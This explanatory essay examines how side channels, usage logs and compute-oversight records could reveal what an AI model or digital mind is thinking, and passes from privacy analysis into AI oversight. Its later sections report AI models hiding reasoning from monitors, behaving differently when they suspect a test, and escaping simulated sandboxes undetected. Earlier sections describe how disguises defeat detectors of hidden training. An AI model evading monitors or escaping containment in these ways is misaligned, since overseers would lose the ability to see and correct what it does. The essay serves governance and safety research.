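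Memory records can reveal content if they show which parts of memory a model accessed as well as how long it ran. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this on an Apple M1, whose processor and GPU share a small, fast memory called a cache. A program on the same computer could detect which part of the cache the model's token lookups had affected. In tests with two small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, the best version of the method identified the disease or stock symbol in a prompt 91% to 95% of the time and recovered 76% to 89% of the tokens in the replies.

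No single observation identified a token. The researchers considered the 3,000 most common tokens, and could place each one the model used in one of 128 groups for TinyLlama or 256 for GPT-2 Medium, which left about 23 or 12 candidates respectively. Another copy of the model then chose the candidate that best fitted the words so far. Identifying one of 3,000 tokens takes about 11.6 bits of information. The cache supplied seven or eight of these, and the rest had to come from knowledge of language. An early mistake could cause later ones because the copy would be continuing the wrong sentence.

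### What a model retains from earlier in a conversation

Most language models keep a separate record for every token in a conversation, so their memory use grows with the conversation. Some newer models replace some of these records with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that they update with each token. A fact mentioned early on may still affect these numbers much later, although no particular number corresponds to it.

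In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues examined what an observer could learn from a model's recurrent state or from the power a chip uses to process it. They used invented personal histories and comments by synthetic authors. In all the tests, the observer knew the model and had trained decoders on other people's histories. The table shows what else the observer needed.

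| What the observer needs | What the decoder inferred | Result | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in the state | Which of four private conditions a person had | 84% and 89% correct in two runs | 25% |
| The same number of values from the state | A person's age | Average error of 6.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Power recordings from a test board performing part of the state calculation | Which of four private conditions a person had | 47 to 51 of 64 people correct | 16 of 64 |
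| Power readings for a whole A100, with repeated requests and known conversations for comparison | A person's age | Average error of 7.8 years, or 9.6 in a more realistic version | 11.3 years |

The results in the first two rows required access to the model's internal numbers, which an outsider would not normally have, but the observer needed less than 0.2% of those numbers. After 24 more turns of conversation about public matters, a decoder could still identify the private condition 42% of the time, compared with 21% when the researchers had replaced the condition in the history.

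The state also affected what the model did. Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations with different private instructions and copied the recurrent state from one into the other. In all 384 pairs, this shifted the model's preference toward the answer called for by the conversation the state came from. If a service deletes the text of an instruction but keeps using the state, the instruction may therefore still influence the model, and someone may still be able to discover it.

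The A100 test is the most relevant to data centers. The model ran in one partition of the GPU, and the observer used an ordinary user account that could read the whole GPU's power draw. The requests being processed contained only public text, but people's earlier histories led the model to use different experts. This changed how long the work took, and the observer could tell from the power readings when it finished.

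The first version of the test required 320 seconds of scheduled measurements per person, during which the GPU repeatedly processed copies of the same conversation. The realistic version kept everything the model normally stores about a conversation and let the observer submit the public requests. Its average error in estimating age was only 1.7 years smaller than the error from assigning everyone the same typical age. This is some evidence of a leak, but the method is a poor way to find out what one person said.

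### Conditions in a large data center

Nobody in these experiments recovered a user's wording from a data-center GPU serving many unrelated people. One difficulty, as with routing, is that each chip handles a batch of requests at once. Fu and colleagues measured batches of 16 conversations in the realistic version, but 15 of these were copies of a single conversation the observer already knew.

Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, used the electromagnetic emissions of a consumer GPU to count the tokens Llama 3.2 1B generated, even in batches of 32. They also found that the emissions depended on the input, but they tested this with a batch of 32 copies of the same text, whereas a real service would mix different texts.

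The signal is weaker still when one meter covers many chips. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes a facility's power use as the sum of the power drawn by many GPUs, which shift rapidly between reading prompts, writing replies and waiting. If the power draw of each of 1,000 GPUs varies independently by about 50 watts, their total will vary by about 50 × √1,000, or 1,600 watts. A 10-watt change in one GPU's draw, caused by one user's text, would be too small to pick out of that total.

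Averaging *n* recordings of the same computation reduces the random part of this noise by a factor of √*n*, so 100 recordings cut it to a tenth. But a user normally asks a question once, and an outsider has no way to make the service answer it again under the same conditions. Someone with a copy of a digital mind and its saved state, however, could repeat the computation as often as they liked.

Distance is another obstacle. Horvath and colleagues inferred a few of the model's parameters from emissions detected 100 centimeters away, through glass, but they needed two million recordings and assumed that they already knew neighboring parameters. They write that exploiting emissions at this range is not yet practical, and that metal shielding would solve the problem. Xiao, Feng and colleagues picked up GPU emissions from several meters away, but used them to learn a model's architecture (how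 its parts are arranged), not what it was processing. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, also inferred details of models' architecture, using power and temperature readings available to an ordinary user account. Nvidia responded by recommending that operators disable such readings on partitioned GPUs, according to Fu and colleagues.

Decoders may also be less accurate on unfamiliar machines. Nazaraliyev and colleagues could tell which of 20 language models was running with 94% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 72% when they trained the decoder on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's.

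Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested newer data-center hardware, a single Nvidia H200. Their program used five-second recordings of the H200's power supply to distinguish training a model, running one and doing other work. It was 97% accurate, including for models that were not in its training data. Choosing among three kinds of work takes less than two bits, so this result is weak evidence about whether the same recordings could reveal text.

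Song and colleagues came closest to testing a shared commercial server. Their observer and the language model ran on separate GPUs and shared only the server's main memory. The method worked with five models of up to 14 billion parameters, as long as the model kept sending data to main memory. With software that companies use to serve models, the data moved in bursts and the signal was too weak to use. Even in favorable setups, the method failed on about a third of newly started models because the decoder could not reliably tell where one reply ended and the next began.

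Many of these obstacles matter less to the operator than to an outsider. The operator can put a sensor on every chip and use its own schedule to see when each request started and finished. Chips that process several users' requests at once would still be a problem, but the operator could avoid it by giving a digital mind its own chip.

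## The usage logs that oversight of computing would keep

Some people who want governments to oversee AI have proposed collecting many of the same records, mostly to find out whether someone is secretly training a powerful model, not what a model is processing. Training a powerful model takes large numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months, and chips are easier to find and count than copies of software.

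### Snapshots, bills and sensors

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that software built into AI chips pause each chip's work at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the part of the model's parameters stored in its memory. The chip's owner would keep the copy, and an inspector would get only a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can recover the parameters from the hash, but if the owner later produces the copy, the inspector can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The owner would also keep records of how it trained the model, which inspectors could check against the copy.

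Inspectors would need to check only a sample of an owner's chips. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) within a month.

A hash works well for something as long and unpredictable as a model's parameters, but it would protect a short message poorly, because an inspector could hash every likely message and look for a match. For a digital mind, the greater danger would be the copy the owner keeps, since it would contain part of the mind.

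A year later, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggested starting with records that already exist. Cloud companies have to know who rents their chips, how many and for how long in order to bill them. This is enough to set an upper limit on a customer's computing:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A customer who rents 100 chips for a year, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform at most about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of that threshold. An overseer could rule this customer out from the bill alone, without looking at a more detailed log.

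For larger customers, providers could also examine power draw, traffic between servers, and how busy the processors and memory were. Providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect such data already to improve their services. Under the proposal, they would keep the details and give regulators summary figures on request, releasing more only for enforcement or legal proceedings. This protection is weaker when an AI company runs its own data centers, because it then keeps the records of its own computing.

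Heim and colleagues describe the records they would use as non-confidential. But they concede in a footnote about measurements from individual servers that "certain types of metadata could risk exposing details of the customer's data". This risk deserved more attention, since later experiments recovered information from timing and routing.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification that rival countries would need to check on each other. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. The other three are activity logs made by the chips themselves, taps that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and external sensors for things like power and temperature. The taps copy the data itself, so they can capture content directly. Gabriel Kulp later worked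 on the study that recovered text from routing traces.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps on a data center's external connections to record hashes of all data that enters or leaves. An auditor could later require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

Two recent bills in the US Congress would require much less. One would make data centers disclose their owners and their energy and water use (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). The other would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

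| Record | How often | Who would see it | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used by a whole data center | Once a year in one bill | A government agency | Effects on the environment |
| Who rented which chips, and for how long | Every few seconds to every few months, depending on the rental | The provider, and a regulator on request | Who the customer is, and the most operations they could have run |
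| Power draw and chip activity | Once a second or much faster | The provider, or an overseer with its own sensor | Whether a job is training, and roughly how large it is |
| Traffic between chips or servers | Random samples | Secured computers that analyze it | Which chips work together, and whether they are doing the declared job |
| Data entering or leaving | Continuously, as hashes | An auditor, with originals going to a secure facility | Whether results of undeclared work are leaving |
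| Parameters in memory | About once every ten days per chip | The owner, with an inspector seeing the hash | Which training run the chip took part in |

### Telling training from inference

Many of the proposed rules would apply to training but not to inference, which is running a finished model. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing exempt work such as climate modeling. Later experiments have made a lot of progress on this.

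Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 jobs from a research cluster, each training one of 26 types of neural network. Decoders had to identify the type from one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors, including power, temperature and memory use. The best decoder was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of a job, but only about 83% with the first minute, perhaps because loading data looks similar for every network. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, so these figures would be too high if recordings of the same job ended up in both the training and test data. Nobody was trying to hide what a job was doing. Every job was also training, so the challenge didn't test whether decoders can tell training from other computing, which is the distinction regulators care about.

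*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a GPU's built-in counters can reveal that it is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models. Their program read nine counters once a second and identified whether a GPU was training with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second recordings that contained no training. If those errors were spread evenly, a GPU that ran only inference would set off about 88 false alarms a day. Heim and colleagues had already warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a company that has to report its customers to a regulator.

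Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program in response. Before the program was trained on any disguises, it missed one of them every time. After it was trained on examples of a disguise, it always detected that disguise. In the hardest test, an evader who had studied how the program worked used disguises that were new to it, and the program detected between 43% and 87% of them. One trick was to run training for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that other work filled most of each window.

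An operator might also report false numbers, since it controls the software that reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs tamper-resistant hardware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals that need no trusted hardware, such as computing speed and memory bandwidth, but they don't provide cryptographic guarantees.

An overseer can also attach its own sensor to the power supply, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. Their most difficult disguise mixed a lot of inference with a form of fine-tuning that changes few parameters. Without earlier examples of this disguise, their program detected it only 48% to 88% of the time. A further test for the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises they tried also slowed training by 28% to 69%, a serious drawback for a large project.

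*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. On one GPU running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Its weak point was the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one hidden training run completely. It also raised fewer false alarms than before, so there was no sign that anything was wrong.

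This approach could be particularly bad for a digital mind's privacy. A mind that took up a new kind of work might set off an alarm just because the work was unfamiliar, and the overseer would probably ask for more detailed records to find out why.

The distinction between training and inference may also weaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives several reasons, including the growing amount of computing that models do while answering. A digital mind that learned continuously would do both at once.

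Rahman and Tajdari call their counters "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving. Their program never reads the model or its data, but someone might still infer sensitive information from the records it collects. Tang and colleagues had used similar readings to identify the type of network, which a company might well want to keep secret.

*TranScope* (2026) recorded detailed counters on an ordinary processor while small language models processed inputs of the same length. The readings differed depending on whether the input was the kind a model had been trained on. A log this detailed might show whether a digital mind was dealing with something familiar, even if it revealed nothing about the subject.

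### Ways to limit what the overseer learns

The simplest protection is to record only coarse totals, which are easy to keep and, as the 100-chip example shows, often sufficient. But a total doesn't show whether a year of computing went to inference or training, and a customer can stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a job among several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that overseers might detect such splitting from the volume of data each group of chips exchanges and the internet addresses it contacts, but that providers would have to share information. An overseer that relied on totals might therefore end up combining records from several companies, and this kind of linking makes a mosaic revealing.

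Deleting records quickly would prevent anyone from building up a long history. The cost is that overseers have less time to discover a violation, and Shavit's figures give a sense of how much this matters. If a chip saves a snapshot on average *f* times a day, the chance that it has saved at least one in the past *t* days is

1 − e^(−*ft*)

If a chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it records at least one is 95% over 30 days but only 50% over a week. If the chips kept their hashes for a week instead of a month, the 771 inspections a year in the earlier example would rise to about 1,450. Quick deletion would also make it harder to trace the cause of an accident discovered months later.

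Another option is to collect detailed records but analyze them in a sealed environment. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", small computing facilities where the overseer supplies and runs the machines while the monitored party controls what information leaves. These clusters require new buildings, equipment and staff. Putting a sensor on every chip could mean making and installing millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but would let more undeclared work go unnoticed.

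Some chips already have sealed areas, and using them would save a lot of construction, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work by storing hashes of a computation's intermediate results and rerunning only selected blocks in a sealed processor, though this leaves the other blocks unchecked.

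*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests having a language model review the logs on site, so that only the model's output has to leave. The model would still draw whatever inferences the logs allow, so the protection depends entirely on controlling that output.

The most restrictive designs release only a result, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues point out that such a small output leaves little room to extract secrets. This is true of a single check, but a daily check could release up to 365 bits a year. The overseer learns very little if the answer is always "pass", but someone who can keep changing the question could learn a lot. The monitored party would need limits on the questions as well as on the size of the answers.

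The main drawback for the overseer is having to decide in advance what to test for. A test for hidden training won't detect another kind of violation that nobody thought of. If the overseer publishes the test so that the monitored party can see it is harmless, cheating becomes easier.

Cryptographers have a stronger version, called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the overseer that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess their fitness for work. Ideally, the employer could confirm that the records support the assessment without learning anything else about them. However, even when privacy isn't needed, there are known limits on how quickly a checker can verify a computation that depends on a component it can only query.

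### A year of hourly logs

Suppose a digital mind rents eight chips from a cloud company for a year. Every hour, the company records how busy the chips were, how much power and memory they used, and how much data they exchanged with each outside address. Over the year, the chips could perform at most about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, or 0.25% of the old US reporting threshold. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their system would not cover this mind. The cloud company might still keep the log for billing and maintenance.

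The log would have 8,760 entries, far too few to reconstruct the mind's words. The table uses invented figures to show what the log could reveal.

| Subject | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waking hours | On most days the chips are 60% busy from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. and nearly idle at night | Whether the mind chose this schedule or keeps the hours of the people it works for |
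| Bursts of effort | One night in March, the chips are 95% busy from midnight to 6 a.m., with almost no outside traffic | What the mind was working on, or whether it was retraining itself |
| Number of copies | For a week in June, memory use rises from 420 to 460 gigabytes | Whether there were extra copies or one copy was keeping more in memory |
| Partners | The morning after the March burst, the mind sends 40 megabytes to a law firm it has never contacted before | What it sent, and why |

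Copies of the same mind can share one set of parameters, so each extra copy might add only its own working memory. If the parameters take 400 gigabytes and each copy needs another 20, the rise in June suggests that two copies joined the original. But a single copy working through a very long document might use as much memory. It would be much easier to count the copies if each one had its own chips.

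The busy night in March stands out only because most other nights were quiet. One day's log would show the six hours of activity but not that they were unusual. The law firm's address suggests that the mind may have had a legal problem, worked on it all night and asked for advice in the morning. But it may equally have been doing a rush job for a new client.

Short events would mostly disappear into the hourly averages, much as a kettle's use does in 15-minute meter readings. The log also would not show whether the mind believed what it was considering, or how it felt about it. If the mind served thousands of users, even the daily schedule might reveal more about when they were awake than about the mind.

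If the company kept only monthly totals, the waking hours would no longer be visible, and the night in March would add just about 2% to that month's activity, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. But the law firm would still be on the list of addresses, so the records would show that the mind had contacted the firm, though not when.

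## What makes some records revealing and others not

A year of hourly usage figures might reveal little about a digital mind beyond its schedule and contacts, while an observer can recover nine-tenths of the tokens in a short passage from its routing trace. The table compares these two records with six others, grading each by whether the observer learned the topic of a thought, its wording or the thinker's attitude. For people, "topic" means a concern that someone could infer from their actions.

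| Record | Interval | What the observer learned | Grade of disclosure | What the observer needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS log of Antoine Jones's Jeep | 7 seconds while moving, for 28 days | Visits to a house where police later found cocaine | Topic | Whose Jeep it was, and Jones's phone records |
| Call records in the Stanford study | One record per call or text, for about six months | One person's heart condition and another's rifle | Topic | Directories of phone numbers |
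| Google Location History in *Chatrie* | About 2 minutes, for 2 hours | Whose phone was near a robbery | Topic at most | The time and place of the robbery |
| Household electricity readings | 2 seconds | Which film a television was showing | Topic, and the film's dialogue by looking it up | A copy of the film |
| Packets of a language model's reply | One packet per token or group of tokens | Whether a conversation was about money laundering | Topic | Thousands of recorded replies to known questions |
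| Routing trace of gpt-oss-20b | Every layer, for every token | 91% of the tokens | Wording | 100 million tokens of text with their traces |
| Emissions of a Raspberry Pi | Every token | Which of 50 words a model was writing | Wording, from a short list | Physical access, and recordings of the same words |
| A digital mind's usage log (invented example) | 1 hour, for a year | Waking hours, a night of unusual effort, contact with a law firm | Topic at most | A directory of network addresses |

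None of the eight records revealed an attitude. Short intervals help an observer, but they don't by themselves explain why some records revealed more than others. Police had a reading from the Jeep every seven seconds and learned nothing about what Jones said inside, because a car's position doesn't depend on the driver's words. An observer could get every line of a film's dialogue from meter readings taken every two seconds, but only if they already had the film. How much an observer can learn depends on how closely the record varies with the thought and on how much the observer already knows.

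### The most a log can disclose

Information theory sets a limit that no decoder can get around. Let *T* be a thought, *R* the record of the computation behind it, and *G* whatever an observer works out from that record. Then

I(*T*; *G*) ≤ I(*T*; *R*) ≤ H(*R*)

I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. H(*R*) is the record's entropy, which can't exceed the number of bits needed to store it. The left-hand part, called the data processing inequality, holds because the observer's conclusions depend on the thought only through the record. Sorting, averaging or decoding a log can make its information easier to use, but can't add information about the thought.

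Observers usually have some background knowledge, *K*, such as the language a mind writes in. Their average uncertainty after seeing the record is then at least

H(*T* | *K*) − H(*R*)

where H(*T* | *K*) is their uncertainty beforehand. A log therefore can't disclose more than its own bits plus what the observer already knows.

Suppose the only log of a digital mind is an hourly count, such as the number of packets it sent, with about a million (2²⁰) possible values. Each count carries at most 20 bits, so the 8,760 counts in a year carry at most 175,200 bits. If the mind writes 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 tokens in an hour. Even at one bit per token, that hour of text contains more information than the year's log.

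One bit per token is a generous assumption, because it means the observer has already used knowledge of language to narrow each token to the equivalent of two equally likely candidates. With 16 equally likely candidates, or four bits per token, the year's log could cover at most 43,800 tokens, which is less than 15 minutes of writing. For arbitrary tokens, at 17 bits each, it could cover about three and a half minutes.

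A log with *N* possible values can raise an observer's chance of guessing a text correctly by a factor of at most *N*, because the observer can make only one best guess for each value. If the hour's text could be any of 2¹⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ equally likely texts, an observer with the full year's log would have at best one chance in 2⁴'⁸⁰⁰ (a number with 1,445 digits) of guessing it exactly.

As with household electricity readings, keeping the log for longer wouldn't help, because each extra hour adds 20 bits of log but also another 180,000 tokens of text. More frequent readings would help. At one bit per token, the log would need to record 50 bits a second to match the text, or one 20-bit count every 0.4 seconds.

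The limit protects predictable text much less. If the mind had spent the hour reciting one of a thousand known books, ten bits would be enough to identify every word.

### Picking one person or topic from a list

Twenty bits are enough to pick out one person from a million, though too few to identify two arbitrary tokens. This is the main reason a few location readings can identify someone. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined 15 months of hourly phone records for 1.5 million people and found that four points single out 95% of them. For four points to narrow 1.5 million people down to a single person, each point has to leave only about one in 35 of the remaining people, since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million, and that takes only about five bits per point.

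Critics objected that so few points would not single people out in a much larger population. One of them, El Emam, had estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on three months of records for a million people. Two points singled out 69% of them, three points 93% and four points 98%.

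They also found that El Emam's method is flawed because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double. In a random fifth of such a population, a person's double would be missing 80% of the time, so most people with a double would look unique. When Farzanehfar and colleagues took 200,000 people from their million, two points singled out 86% of them. From that result, El Emam's method gives an estimate that only 30% of the full million are unique, since 30% plus 80% of the other 70% makes 86%. In fact, about 70% of the million were unique.

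A statistical model estimates that four location points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. This is plausible, because singling out one person among 60 million takes only about six more bits of information than among 1 million. The accompanying mathematical proof guarantees only that at least 22% would be singled out with four points and 87% with five. The proof also assumes that people move independently of one another, which isn't true within a family.

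Results vary between places too. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of the frequent callers it studied in Shenzhen, China, and that adding more points raised the share to only about 80%.

A trace that is unique to one person still has to be linked to a name. In a 2007 study, Krumm looked up the apparent home addresses of 172 drivers in a free telephone directory and named only about 5% of them. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave a similar job to AI agents. The agents worked out where each phone was at night and during working hours, looked up the two addresses, and searched the web for someone with links to both. They named 18 of 43 Swiss volunteers correctly and one wrongly, averaging $2.24 and 17 minutes each. The researchers had judged from their own searches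 that only 25 of the 43 could be fully identified, so the agents named 72% of those.

Thees and colleagues simulated the traces around the volunteers' real homes and workplaces, and real traces might be harder to interpret. But the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer models would probably do better. The location data supplied little more than two addresses, and the names came from public sources. A company website listed 33 of the volunteers by name.

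Removing the obvious links to outside information may not be enough to prevent this. The publishers of a dataset on 100,000 people in Japan had replaced its map coordinates and dates with numbers counted from an undisclosed starting point. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) recovered both in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*. They compared the density of the traces, in eight orientations, with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities and found a near-perfect match with Nagoya. Identifying one of those 80 combinations takes less than seven bits of information.

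Researchers worked out the dates of a set of activity records by looking for weekdays on which people behaved as they did at weekends. They found five, and only one starting date between 2015 and 2024, September 15, 2019, made all five fall on Japanese public holidays. On that calendar, an unexplained drop in activity on day 27 coincided with Typhoon Hagibis. If an operator removed the names and times from a digital mind's log, the log might still show a similar rhythm of busy and quiet hours, which someone could match to the mind's public activity.

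Topics can be as easy to identify as people, and a single hourly count has twice the capacity needed to pick one topic from a list of a thousand. But the count would have to differ reliably from topic to topic, and a total for a whole hour probably wouldn't. The observer also needs a list that includes the true topic, because a decoder that can only choose from its list will otherwise return a wrong one.

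### What a copy adds

To train a decoder for someone's brain, researchers need recordings made while the person sees, hears or imagines something known to the researchers. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, describes Han and Chen's argument, drawn from studies of brain-computer interfaces, that the results depend on task design, calibration to the individual, and the person's cooperation or resistance. Someone who refuses to take part, or thinks about something else during calibration, can spoil the training data.

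A digital mind doesn't have this protection if an observer has a copy of it, because the copy can produce training data for as long as the observer can pay to run it. Nuriyev and Kulp trained their routing decoder on 100 million tokens of text and found that accuracy declined gradually when they used less. A person reading 250 words a minute, or roughly 330 tokens, would take about 5,000 hours to read that much. One copy processing 50 tokens a second would take 23 days, and a thousand copies working in parallel would take 33 minutes.

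An observer with a copy can also test guesses by running it on each candidate text and comparing the resulting log with the real one. The information limit still applies, though. If about a billion texts are equally plausible and the log holds 20 bits, roughly a thousand of them will match it on average, and the observer can't use the log to tell them apart.

A copy of the mind may be the most important background knowledge an observer can have. Suppose an observer has a mind's saved state and knows everything it received except which of 1,000 questions someone asked. Ten bits of information would identify the question, so a very coarse log could be enough. The observer could then give that question to the copy and watch it repeat the original's work, including steps the original never disclosed. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so to get an exact transcript, the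 observer would also need the random numbers the original used.

A mind that learns would gradually become less like its copy. People's habits also change gradually. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* tracked which apps 3.5 million people used each month for a year, and found that each person's set changed slowly, at a roughly constant rate. A digital mind could change faster, for instance if its owner retrained it overnight.

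Nuriyev and Kulp did not test their decoder on a different model, so it is hard to say how quickly a decoder would go out of date. A mind that had been learning for a month would presumably be much closer to its copy than one model family is to another, but nobody has measured how that learning would affect a routing decoder.

Drift may also protect a mind less than expected, because the mind can supply new training data. Nuriyev and Kulp describe an observer who collects traces of ordinary work whose text is available, trains a decoder on them, and applies it to traces of confidential work. A digital mind that answered the public's questions all day would keep providing pairs of text and trace. An observer with access to its logs could update the decoder every night and might not need a copy.

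### Thinking that never becomes text

The link between a model's words and its reasoning is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A complete transcript of such a session might contain only the question and the answer.

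Part of the cause is that models have become better at predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to four bits per token. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training are better at reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence and mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so can do more computation before each token.

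Lower perplexity also helps the observer, because someone who uses a better model to fill the gaps in a record needs fewer bits per token and can recover more of the text from the same log. As models improve, their wording may become easier to recover but contain less of their reasoning.

A resource log covers silent work too, but it may not show how hard that work was. A conventional language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token completes a proof or a greeting, so its processor time could be the same for both. A routing trace or memory contents might differ, but a decoder would have to learn from examples of known silent thoughts to interpret the difference.

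Even with a copy, such examples are hard to get. Suppose researchers ask the copy for 17 × 24 + 9, allow no written working, and label the recording "408", which is 17 × 24. The copy might instead calculate 17 × 25, which is 425, and subtract 8. It would reach the correct answer, 417, without calculating 408, and the decoder would learn from a false label. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem when they inferred a private condition from a model's recurrent state, because they had written the condition into the conversation themselves. Their experiment shows that a decoder can detect what a model retains from a text, which is easier to check than a conclusion the model reached silently.

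Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning. When AISI told them to omit particular things, recent models did so more successfully than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models were following explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96% of runs in one AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. If a decoder is trained on a copy that suspects an experiment, the copy's computation may differ from the original's during normal work, and the decoder may learn patterns that the original seldom produces.

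Records of a model's actions can also fail to reveal its plans. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so an action log is more useful when a plan takes many steps.

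Attitude is even harder to infer from a person's words. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's self-descriptions, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Current models may do better, but those two inferred little about the writers' personalities even with the full text.

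Brain researchers have a related problem when they infer a mental process from activity in one region. According to Horiuchi's summary, Poldrack argues that the strength of the inference depends on how selective the region is and how likely the process was in the first place. The same applies to logs. Even if a pattern usually appears when a digital mind doubts a statement, most of its appearances could be false alarms if the mind rarely doubts anything, as with the flags for rare topics.

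An observer with a copy could measure how often the pattern appears, but would need to know whether the copy really doubted the statement in each run. If the observer told it to write as a skeptic, they would know what task it was doing but not whether it had any doubt. If they asked it afterward, they would have to rely on its own account.

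## Whether inferring a mind's thoughts from its records counts as reading them

Suppose an overseer runs a decoder on a digital mind's routing trace and concludes, without seeing a word the mind wrote, that it was thinking about a lawsuit. The rules that should apply to the trace depend partly on whether the overseer has read the mind's thoughts or only guessed at them.

### The case that inference is not reading

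In his dissent in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court case about scanning a house for heat from grow lights, Justice Stevens distinguished surveillance that gives direct access to a private place from "the thought processes used to draw inferences from information in the public domain". He argued that heat that has left a house is public, like the smell of cooking, and that a neighbor might notice snow melting faster on one part of the roof. The agents had measured the heat and drawn inferences from it, and Stevens found it "quite absurd" to call their thinking a search, whether they concluded correctly that Kyllo was growing marijuana or wrongly that someone was taking a sauna.

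Ordinary life depends on the freedom to draw conclusions. Someone who notices that a colleague leaves early every Thursday and comes back with a bandaged arm may suspect medical treatment. Mentioning the suspicion might be rude, but nobody could obey a rule against having it.

Inferences can also be wrong. If an overseer decides that a mind spent the night preparing for a lawsuit when it was translating a novel, the overseer has learned nothing about its thoughts, and it would be wrong to call the guess "mind reading". Horiuchi has a similar worry about people. A law that labels every statistical output "mental data" could, on this view, turn a doubtful interpretation into an official fact about someone.

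The point about error is true but doesn't show that inference is harmless. Horiuchi gives the example of an employer who receives a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable. If the score is wrong, the applicant may lose the job because of a mistake. If it is right, the employer has learned something private and can use it against the applicant. A better decoder makes the first harm less likely and the second more likely.

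### The case that it is

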